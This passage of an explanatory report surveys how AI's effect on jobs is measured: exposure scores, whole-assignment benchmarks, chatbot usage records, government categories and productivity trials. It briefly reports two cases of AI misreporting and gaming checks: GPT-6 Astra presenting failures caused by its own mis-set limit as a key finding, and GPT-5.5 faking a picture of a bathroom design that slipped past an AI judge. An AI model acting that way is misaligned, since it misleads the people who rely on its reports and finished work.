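Defenders reply that the scores can be wrong about how much of each job is exposed and still rank jobs usefully. A researcher who compares employment in more and less exposed occupations needs only the ranking. The best evidence for this view comes from Henseke and colleagues, who had nine models rate 44 common work activities in each of 25 occupational groups. The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model, but the rank correlation between any two models was between 0.74 and 0.92. Lowering the threshold from halving the time an activity takes to saving a quarter of it raised the share from 4% to 29% but barely changed the ranking.

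Critics of the levels accept part of this argument. Yin writes in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* that exposure measures are still useful indicators of where AI is advancing fastest, and asks researchers to publish a range instead of one number. In *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, calls the scores conjecture rather than measurement, but considers them valuable while governments lack detailed data on how workers use AI.

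However, the evidence on rankings conflicts. In a Northwestern University article, Yin says that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". The conflict may come from a difference in method. Yin and colleagues made each model choose a single category for each task, as Eloundou and colleagues had done, whereas Henseke and colleagues let each model spread its rating over several. When Henseke and colleagues had the same model rate tasks both ways, the agreement between the two sets of ratings was only 0.57, lower than between any two of their nine models.

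The choice of score also affects the results. Mouchel and colleagues compared the 2023 ranking of occupations with a version of their index adjusted to match records of what people use Claude for. The rank correlation was 0.92 when software-dependent tasks got half credit, but 0.54 when only direct exposure counted.

Much of the agreement probably comes from ranking desk jobs above manual ones, which is easy. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* argues that the Felten and Eloundou scores largely measure how much mental work a job involves. Webb's index, built from the text of AI patents, has almost no correlation with either. Lund and colleagues report that Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) found that exposure scores from the past decade often agreed weakly or even pointed in opposite directions, and that a combination of several scores predicted unemployment risk better than any one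 of them.

The ratings are much less reliable for ranking office jobs against one another. In the public-sector study, the tasks on which the models disagreed most were mainly administrative and clerical. Among tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed, their scores were barely better than chance at identifying the ones people bring to Claude. Scores for individual occupations can also change a lot. In the adjusted index, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21. All of these rankings place accountants above roofers, but they disagree on whether paralegals are more exposed than court reporters.

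## Tests of AI on complete office assignments

Most of the raters who disagree about paralegals have never watched an AI system do a paralegal's work. Some researchers test the systems directly by giving them whole pieces of paid work, with the files a professional would have, and having someone judge the results. Two large tests of this kind came out in the autumn of 2025, and their results seemed to contradict each other. The best model in one test matched or beat professionals in nearly half of cases, while the best agent in the other succeeded on one project in forty.

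### GDPval

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, Patwardhan and colleagues picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 assignments for each occupation, based on their own work, and completed them. A typical assignment took experts about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quotation from a client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and find the relevant international standards online.

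Other experts then compared the professional's version with the AI's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. According to *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, a post on Mollick's blog One Useful Thing, the models lost mainly on formatting and on following instructions exactly, and much less on invented facts. Mollick expected the next generation to beat the experts on average, and it soon did. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% of comparisons and tying another 14%, according to Brand and Burnham's comparison of three tests for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

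These percentages show which document an expert preferred, and Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how the judges chose. A judge may have thought like a customer with money at stake or gone by appearance. Over half of the assignments also depend on web research, and about 5% are set at a time that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

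### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used work that clients had already bought. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected 240 projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Clients had paid about $600 per project on average, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. The hours were not independently timed, but they correlate with what the freelancers earned.

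The projects are mostly design and multimedia work, because the team chose only projects that people could judge by looking or listening. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. Another spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments. Three judges decided whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%.

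### Why the first scores differed

The evidence that project length explains the difference in results is weak, even though the freelance projects took four times as long as the GDPval assignments. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers. The models' success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models couldn't do some work that takes a professional little time, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

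A third test also suggests that longer assignments are not necessarily harder for AI. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert about two hours. The best model scored only 30% in February 2026, far below the best model's score on the seven-hour GDPval assignments. Mercor had refined the tasks to make them harder for models and mixed the useful documents with irrelevant ones.

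File types probably mattered more. GDPval mostly requires text, spreadsheets and other office files, which language models produce easily. The freelance projects require 3D models, video and audio, and the agents had poor tools for making them. Some worked on a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop, and Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software. However, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the team extended the time limit and added software, so the equipment can't account for most of the gap.

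Both tests count a tie as a success, so the standard for acceptable work is nominally the same. It is probably harder to meet in the freelance projects, where a client gets a package of parts that must all work. A plain-looking quotation with the right prices is still usable, but an advertisement with clumsy animation isn't. The freelance tasks are also more realistic, because Mazeika and colleagues used real commissions, but most office workers never make a 3D model. GDPval's spreadsheets and reports are closer to what an accountant or administrator produces.

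### Scores in 2026

Scores have risen since 2025. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed on 38 of the freelance projects (15.8%), compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scores rose partly because each agent now had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. All three models had these advantages, so Fable 5's lead must come from something else, such as the models' abilities or its larger budget.

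Even Fable 5's better work often fell short of professional quality. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's ring much better than earlier attempts, but still unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude.

Other developers have made harder tests. Agents' Last Exam, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks in 55 occupations. Experts adapted the tasks from projects they had completed. The College Fix's *Far from human-level* reports that no system completed more than a quarter of the tasks, or any in the hardest tier. The testing firm Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase from projects that last several weeks, with the requirements scattered across thousands of chat messages, emails and meeting transcripts. Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of the tasks,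 according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

Epoch AI's test is smaller but closer to a real job. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from the institute's own work, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and got about the same context as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt and no human help.

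The two leading models scored 65%, but Hong and colleagues explain that this does not mean they are 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their outputs if an employee had submitted them. They did best at coding and data analysis, and worse where the task required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text-length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

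The models that fell short in Hong's November test included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the institute's index of general AI capability. This is strong evidence that a high score on general benchmarks doesn't mean a model can replace a worker. It is weaker evidence about other offices, because it comes from a few tasks at one research institute that set its own standard. Progress there has still been fast. In February 2026, one of the institute's researchers gave agents some of his own work for Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, and they failed every task.

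| Test | Work tested | What the score counts | Leading score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Assignments in 44 occupations, about 7 hours each | Wins and ties against a professional | 74% (February) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, about 29 hours each | Projects at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (July) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, about 2 hours each | Marks from an AI judge with a checklist | 30% (February) |
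| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | Tasks on which the model met every criterion | 3% (June) |
| Epoch AI's own work | 11 tasks at a research institute | Criteria met | 65% (October) |

Much of the spread comes from the third column. Suppose a project has 20 criteria and a model has an 85% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet 85% of the criteria on average, but all 20 only about 4% of the time (0.85^20).

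In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026. This approach suits buyers of expensive AI, but GDPval's wider selection is more useful for estimating how many office workers AI affects.

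### What the assignments leave out

In all three tests that Brand and Burnham compared, the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. An employee given an unclear request would ask what the client wants, show a draft and revise it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply everything the worker needs, which is fairly realistic for a freelancer. Office staff, however, have to find out which of four spreadsheets is current, or know how the finance director likes figures presented. The scattered files in AA-Briefcase reproduce part of this problem.

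A client may also not know what to ask. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is a test of tax work from a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. In one case, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax exclusion of up to $250,000. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through and she had to find another buyer.

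A model that misses a tax deadline in a test loses some marks, but a human tax adviser who missed it could lose the client or face a claim for the money, so they have a reason to look for deadlines that nobody mentioned. A firm that uses an agent still needs someone to take responsibility for the advice, and that person will want to check it.

Delegating an assignment to AI may not be worthwhile if checking the result takes too long. Suppose a professional needs H hours for an assignment, the AI's version is good enough with probability p, and checking it takes c hours. If the professional has to start over when the AI's version fails, delegation takes c + (1 − p)H hours of their time on average, which saves pH − c hours. With GDPval's figures from February, p is 0.74 and H is 7, so delegation saves time if checking takes less than 5.2 hours. For Fable 5 on the freelance projects, p is 0.158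 and H is 29, so the limit is 4.6 hours. If checking takes two hours, delegation saves 45% of the professional's time on the GDPval assignment and 9% on the freelance project.

The centre capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If every attempt had reached that cap, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the $600 that clients paid on average. The true figure is lower because many attempts cost less than the cap. The calculation also leaves out the value of failed drafts, some of which may be worth repairing.

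In another respect it is too optimistic, because it assumes that the checker is always right. The centre built an AI judge and tuned it until its pass rate on older models matched that of the human judges. On newer models its pass rate was more than double theirs, at 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.33% for Opus 4.8. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, while the 3D model was malformed. The AI judge missed the fault, as would a manager who looked only at the picture. A checker has to open the model in the right software to catch it.

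Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores on such tests would not mean end-to-end automation of digital professions. They expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

### Simulating the worker step by step

Tests on complete assignments are expensive and cover few occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, July 2026) estimates that GDPval's assignments cost more than $500,000 to produce and cover under 5% of American occupations. The paper proposes two cheaper methods that could cover the whole economy.

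The first method is to generate short test questions for each of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. Wan and colleagues searched about 4.5 million public conversations with chatbots for questions from real work, but found enough for only 143 activities. For the rest, they had a language model play a worker and write the questions. Another model judged the answers. The questions for GDPval's occupations cost less than $1,000, and scores on them had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's assignments are better in quality and closer to finished work.

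The second method is the researchers' alternative to the rubric ratings of exposure. They have a language model play a worker who does a task with the help of a chatbot. It breaks the task into steps and estimates how long each step takes now and how much of that time the chatbot would save. The researchers run the simulation three times, add up the savings each time and take the median.

Using a recent rubric based on Eloundou and colleagues' work, a model estimated that AI could save a restaurant host 80% to 100% of the time spent taking dining reservations. A simulation put the saving at 0% to 25%. Updating the waiting list and calling guests back, for example, would go faster only if the chatbot were connected to the restaurant's system.

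In the simulation, a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of the 857 occupations. Under the rubric, the share was 68.7%. Part of this gap is probably because the simulated worker had only a chatbot. An agent with access to the booking system could update the waiting list itself. Wan and colleagues list the restriction to chatbots among the main limits of their work.

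The worker in the simulation is still a language model. Its estimates of how people spend their day could be as wrong as a rater's, and nobody has timed real hosts to check them. But a restaurant manager can read the list of steps and see which estimate is wrong, whereas a rubric gives her only a score.

The steps also show that physical work is the most common obstacle to further savings. Other obstacles include live conversation, privacy rules and company software that a chatbot can't reach. A better model wouldn't remove the privacy and software obstacles, but an employer could remove some of them by giving an AI system access to its records.

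## Records of what people use AI for at work

Tests measure what AI systems can do, but not how often office workers give them tasks. The companies that run the large chatbots have the best evidence on how often they do, because they have records of the conversations. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have all published analyses of their own records since 2025.

### From a conversation to an occupation

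A chatbot's records seldom include the user's job. If someone asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error, the company can see the conversation but not whether the person is an accountant, a school secretary or a student. Researchers therefore match the conversation to the O*NET tasks or activities it most resembles, look up which occupations do them, and count the conversation as use of AI in that kind of work.

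In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) studied millions of conversations with Claude to see which work tasks people use it for. The paper was the first in the Anthropic Economic Index, a continuing series on how people use the company's models. Claude does much of the reading of these conversations. For *Economic primitives* (2026), a later report in the series, Anthropic asked Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user was working, studying or dealing with a personal matter, and how much autonomy the user gave the model.

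Microsoft's *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) classifies what the user wants separately from what the AI does. In its example of a person with a faulty computer, the user's goal is to resolve a computer problem, while the AI's action is to advise someone on technology. GPT-4o summarises both in the style of O*NET, and a second program ranks 332 work activities by their similarity to the summaries. GPT-4o then goes down the ranking in batches of 20 and decides which activities match. In 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action had no activity in common.

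Three of the researchers classified 195 conversations by hand to check the software's labels. Their agreement was about 0.51 with one another and about 0.40 with the software, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Many conversations had no clearly correct label because O*NET's activities overlap.

A bigger problem is that users may not belong to the occupation their requests are counted under. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, which links a survey to usage records, finds that managers make up 23% of respondents but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions. Managers presumably use Claude mostly for other work. When a manager asks for a script to clean up a data file, the request raises the measured exposure of programmers.

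### Anthropic's observed exposure

The best-known measure comes from *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic. It combines O*NET's task lists for about 800 occupations, records of Claude's use, and the 2023 task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The usage records cover both conversations and automatic requests from other companies' software.

A task counts as covered if it passes two tests. It must appear at least 100 times in work-related use, which is about 0.0025% of the traffic and so implies a sample of roughly four million. Eloundou and colleagues must also have rated it as exposed, either directly or with extra software. Covered tasks get full weight if the use is fully automating and half weight if it is complementary, with mixtures in between. Massenkoff and McCrory then average over the occupation's tasks:

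observed exposure = Σ (w × c × a) / Σ w

Here w is Claude's estimate of the share of working time the task takes, c is 1 if the task is covered and 0 otherwise, and a is the weight between 0.5 and 1.

The earlier occupation has ten equal tasks, of which three are directly exposed and four are software-dependent, so its half-credit theoretical score is 0.5. If Claude's records show enough use for four of those seven tasks, two of them automating and two complementary, observed exposure is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/10, or 0.3. If people automated all seven, observed exposure would be 0.7, higher than the theoretical score, because a software-dependent task gets full weight once people use Claude to automate it.

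Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, largely because of automatic requests from companies' software. Data entry keyers reach 67%, and financial analysts are also near the top. About 30% of American workers are in occupations with no observed exposure, such as cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

A task counts as covered once it passes the threshold, whether one programmer in a hundred uses Claude for it or all of them do, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that Claude does three-quarters of programmers' work.

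By the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and 90% in office and administrative jobs. Observed exposure in computer and mathematical jobs is 33%, partly because the measure counts complementary use at half weight. Tasks with some recorded use therefore fill between 33% and 66% of working time in those jobs, depending on how much of the use is complementary.

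Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that some tasks rated as exposed to AI do not appear in Claude usage data because of weak models, legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. For example, they had never seen Claude authorise a drug refill with a pharmacy, though the 2023 raters considered that task fully exposed. People may also do these tasks with another company's product. The usage data are from 2025, and use has grown quickly since.

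The ratings more closely match the tasks people do use Claude for. Tasks that the raters called directly exposed are about 15% of all tasks but account for 68% of Claude's use, while tasks they called unexposed account for 3%. This doesn't show that the ratings are a good guide to individual tasks, because a few very popular ones, such as writing code, can account for most of the 68%.

### Automating and complementary use

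Giving complementary use half weight is a judgement about what threatens jobs, and the line between complementary and automated use is not sharp. Anthropic counts a session as automated if the user gives an instruction ("translate this document") and lets Claude carry it out, or if the user only sends the result back for another try. In both cases the user does little of the work.

The same task can be classified differently depending on the product used. The June report compares ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, with Claude Code, which works more independently. The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median session in Claude Code has a single prompt. A marketing assistant who switched from chat or Cowork to Claude Code would therefore probably raise her occupation's observed exposure, even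 if she published the same posts.

### Microsoft's measure from Copilot

Tomlinson and colleagues started from 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the other half were conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. An activity counts if it makes up at least 0.05% of the use. Its contribution to an occupation's score is then the product of three numbers:

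- how often the AI completed the user's task, as judged by a language model
- how often the AI showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity
- how important the activity is to the occupation

An activity adds 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.10, to an occupation's score if it has a quarter of the occupation's weight, the AI completes it 80% of the time, and it shows moderate scope half the time. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score from users' goals and another from the AI's actions, and average the two.

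| Occupational group | Copilot score |
|---|---|
| Media and communication workers | 0.38 |
| Information and record clerks | 0.33 |
| Baggage porters, bellhops and concierges | 0.30 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.24 |
| Financial specialists | 0.23 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | 0.17 |
| Construction trades workers | 0.07 |
| Legal support workers | 0.06 |

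The scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so theory and use broadly match. But concierges score the same as computer occupations. Legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals, score no higher than building labourers, although paralegals were among the most exposed occupations in the adjusted index by Mouchel and colleagues. One likely explanation is that people rarely used a free consumer chatbot for legal support work in 2024, so many of the activities fell below the threshold.

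Microsoft has since repeated the exercise in *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which classified February 2026 conversations with its workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Between 82% and 89% of use was for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT in an earlier study. Almost 60% of prompts asked for information or for improvements to existing text, and editing alone made up nearly a quarter. Use was still patchy, with almost half of the work activities in consulting firms absent from their records.

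### One company's customers

People choose an AI product partly to suit their work, so each company's records describe its own customers. About 30% of the Claude users in the Anthropic survey work in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees, and people in those jobs also account for roughly 30% of Claude's use. A measure based on Claude will therefore tend to show programmers as exposed, and it will miss lawyers who use a specialist legal service. Mouchel and colleagues warn against taking low use of Claude as a sign that AI can't help.

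Companies' data also leave out some of their own products, which matters particularly for office jobs. Microsoft's 2026 study omits use inside Word and Outlook, such as a request to summarise an email thread. Google's ATLAS project (2026) covers about 15 million interactions with the company's Gemini models, but Google's *Understanding the AI economy* lists Google Workspace, Google Translate, the company's business AI platforms and agentic coding among the uses the project does not cover.

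Even so, the companies report the same broad pattern. TechInformed reports that Google's sample covered 6 to 19 April 2026, and that only 3% of occupations, including software testers and human resources specialists, had Gemini use in more than three-quarters of their tasks. Axios' *Google: AI adoption at work is broad, but automation remains limited* (2026) reports use in 70% of occupations, which hold 90% of American jobs, but in only 21% of the tasks in a typical job. Less than 10% of interactions seemed to be attempts to automate non-routine mental work. Anthropic has reported more automation, as one would expect given how many of its customers are programmers.

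Shares of use are hard to compare over time, because an activity's share can fall even as the activity grows. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a European index of AI hiring, and it also applies to chatbots. Counts and colleagues found that requests for information fell as a share of Copilot use in 2025, but people may have made just as many of them while making more requests of other kinds.

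OpenAI has data that are closer to direct observation of workers. Some large organisations that buy its ChatGPT Enterprise product record their employees' job titles. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) matched these titles to 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each adopted the product. Marketing and communications staff sent more messages than executives, and early-career workers sent many more than senior ones. The records don't show whether AI is helping early-career workers or taking over their work.

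### Surveys of workers and firms

Company records can't show who doesn't use AI, so researchers also ask workers. Counts and colleagues cite two American surveys. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 23% of workers used AI for work at least weekly in 2024, and 9% used it daily. A Gallup poll in 2025 found that 40% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year, double the share in 2023. In the same poll, 19% used it weekly and 8% daily. The weekly figure is probably lower in the 2025 poll because the surveys differ, not because use fell.

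Both surveys predate much of the growth in use. Chatterji and colleagues find that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted it by June 2025, output rose nearly fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers using it more. Surveys that only record whether people use AI would not measure this increase among existing users.

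Adoption figures for firms are even harder to interpret, because a company counts as a user however few of its employees use AI. Microsoft reported in October 2024 that nearly 70% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used its 365 Copilot. Smaller firms may be far behind. Chatterji and colleagues compared listed American companies with and without ChatGPT Enterprise, and found that the adopters were larger, were more valuable and spent more on research. They published only a random sample of the adopters to protect OpenAI's commercial information, so readers can't calculate an adoption rate from their data. Some of the companies they counted as non-adopters may use a competitor's product.

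In April 2026, Anthropic began asking Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. About 9,700 answers could be linked to usage records. Across occupations, users' estimates were higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. Nearly 60% chose a higher range for the next year than for the present, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

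People with at least 15 years' experience put the current share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation, tacit knowledge that beginners lack. But the respondents were all regular Claude users, and people who had found it useless would have stopped using it.

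### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five of these measures into a single classification for people choosing a career, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three of the measures are theoretical (Felten and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, and the GPT-3.5 ratings by Eisfeldt and colleagues), and two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, are based on observed use.

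The five scores have different units, so the Bureau first replaced each with a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. Eloundou and colleagues had published six versions of their score, and the Bureau took the median of the six ranks. Some sources lacked scores for some occupations, so the Bureau estimated 211 of the 4,155 values (831 occupations times five sources) from the other sources and the occupation's broad group.

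It then calculated each occupation's median rank across the theoretical sources and across the observed ones. Suppose an occupation ranks at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30 on the theoretical measures and at 0.70 and 0.10 on the observed ones. The theoretical median is 0.80, regardless of how far the 0.30 falls below it. The observed median is 0.40, because the median of two numbers is their average, so an odd result from one source moves the median halfway towards that result. Finally, a clustering algorithm, which groups items that lie close together, sorted the 831 occupations by their two medians into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

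The Bureau states several limits on what a category means:

- It is not a forecast of employment or wages. Employment in a "very high" occupation may not fall, and a "low" occupation isn't necessarily safe.
- It does not estimate how likely firms are to adopt AI, how many workers AI will replace or how much productivity will rise.
- It compares occupations with one another, so "high" does not mean high in any absolute sense.
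- It does not separate automating from complementary use.

Because of the third limit, no occupation would change category if AI became much better, by the same proportion, at every occupation's tasks.

Three of the five sources depend on the same rubric, so an error in it would affect all three. Eloundou and colleagues created the rubric, Eisfeldt and colleagues used it, and Anthropic counts only tasks that the rubric's 2023 ratings allow. The theoretical sources assume AI no newer than mid-2023, and Microsoft's usage data are mostly from 2024. The classification is still a sensible way to present these measures to the public, because it discards their levels, which are their weakest part.

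### How much the choices matter

The indices agree most when they measure something general. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a rating of exposure to language models correlates at 0.83 with the Felten index. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compares 11 measures across 207 occupations and finds that a single dimension, roughly how relevant AI is to mental work, explains 62% of the variation. A second dimension, which separates measures of AI's help from measures of its ability to replace people, brings the total to 77%. Two indices can therefore both classify a job as involving AI-relevant work but differ on what that means for the worker.

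Mouchel and colleagues show how much the number of workers counted as exposed depends on how the score is built. Besides the credit for software-dependent tasks, they varied whether the models received evidence and instructions to break the task into steps. They also varied whether the models had equal weight or weights that brought the combined score closest to recorded use of Claude. The seven models and the rubric stayed the same. The table gives the millions of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

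| | Models without evidence | Models with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 69.0 | 39.0 |
| Weights fitted to Claude use | 49.9 | 30.1 |

The fitting lowers the count because about 92% of the tasks have no recorded use that passes Anthropic's tests. The best fit is therefore the one closest to zero, and the procedure gave half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings. A zero may mean that AI can't do the task, that people haven't tried it yet, or that they use another product, and the fit can't fully distinguish these cases. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the equal-weight version for describing what AI can do rather than who has adopted it.

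### Who the exposed workers are

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no observed exposure, using survey data from just before ChatGPT's release. The exposed group earned 47% more on average, and its share of women was 16 percentage points higher. Graduate degrees were held by 17.4% of the exposed group and 4.5% of the unexposed group. The unexposed group includes many cooks, dishwashers and bartenders, which explains much of the difference in pay and education.

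Tomlinson and colleagues find almost no relationship between an occupation's Copilot score and its wages, with a correlation of 0.13 when occupations are weighted by number of workers. Retail sales workers, a large and poorly paid group, score 0.30, slightly above computer occupations. Their activities, such as answering customers' questions and explaining products, are common in conversations with a consumer chatbot, whereas Claude's business customers use it heavily for code.

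The evidence for the finding about women is weaker than it seems. Women hold many of the clerical and customer service jobs that score high, but they make up only 12% of the respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to usage records. Among those respondents, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, even after adjusting for occupation. If Claude's users in general resemble this group, the records of automated clerical work come mostly from men, many of whom work in other occupations.

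These differences would affect who gets help if a government directed retraining money at exposed workers. Under the 2023 ratings, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of American workers and 34.2% of the highest-paid fifth are in occupations that score above 0.5. In the version that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude's use, the shares are 0.5% and 38.4%. A programme that relied on the fitted index would leave out almost all of the lowest-paid workers, partly because few people use Claude for the kind of work those workers do.

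## Experiments on AI and workers' productivity

Company records show that people ask AI to draft replies to customers, but not whether they help more customers as a result. To find out, researchers give an AI tool to some workers, withhold it from others and compare how much each group gets done.

### What random assignment can show

When an experiment randomly assigns some workers an AI tool, the workers with and without it should be similar on average in skill, motivation and type of work. A productivity gap too large to be explained by chance can then be attributed to the tool. Surveys of AI users don't assign the tool at random, and the people who adopt it first may already be the fastest workers.

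Some workers given an AI tool don't use it, so researchers often estimate two effects. The effect of access is the average difference between workers who had the tool, including those who never used it, and workers who didn't have it. The effect of use is the average effect on workers who took up the tool because they had access. Researchers calculate it by dividing the effect of access by the share of workers who did so. If access saves the average worker one hour a week and a third of workers take up the tool because of it, those users save about three hours each on average, assuming the tool does nothing for the rest.

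A trial measures output per worker, not the number of jobs. Workers with and without AI all stay employed during the trial, which usually lasts a few weeks or months, and the employer seldom changes its prices or hiring because of it. If support workers with AI resolve 15% more issues, the firm might later employ fewer of them, or more if cheaper service brings in enough customers, as in the earlier elasticity example.

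### The early trials

Noy and Zhang published one of the first trials in 2023. They gave writing tasks to about 450 college-educated professionals, some of whom were given ChatGPT. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT raised quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, so a gain of 0.45 would lift an average writer above about two-thirds of the group, though weaker writers gained most.

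Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. They compared each worker's change in output with the change among colleagues who didn't have the assistant yet, a method called difference-in-differences. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Novices and less skilled workers gained roughly 30% to 34%, and the most experienced gained little. The company didn't choose at random who got the assistant first, so the evidence is a little weaker than that from a randomised trial. The researchers suggest that the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, which would make it an example of AI learning tacit knowledge from the traces that knowledge leaves in writing.

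*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a trial of the April 2023 version of GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked through 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Human graders gave their work about 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for the group without GPT-4.

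The other consultants had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, in a case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short course on writing prompts. The difference between the two AI groups is small enough to be chance. The AI groups' recommendations nevertheless scored higher for coherence, at 6.9 and 7.3 against 5.9 for the group without AI.

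The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary of what AI can do. Two tasks may look equally hard to a consultant even though AI can do only one of them.

### Email, meetings and teams

Most early trials covered a single occupation or a set exercise. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 people doing their normal jobs at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model inside email, documents and video meetings. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, used the software's logs to measure how people spent their time over six months.

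Before the trial, participants spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours. The cut was 3.6 hours, or 31%, for people who became regular users because they got access. Regular use meant using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The two figures imply that access turned only about 36% of workers into regular users (1.3/3.6).

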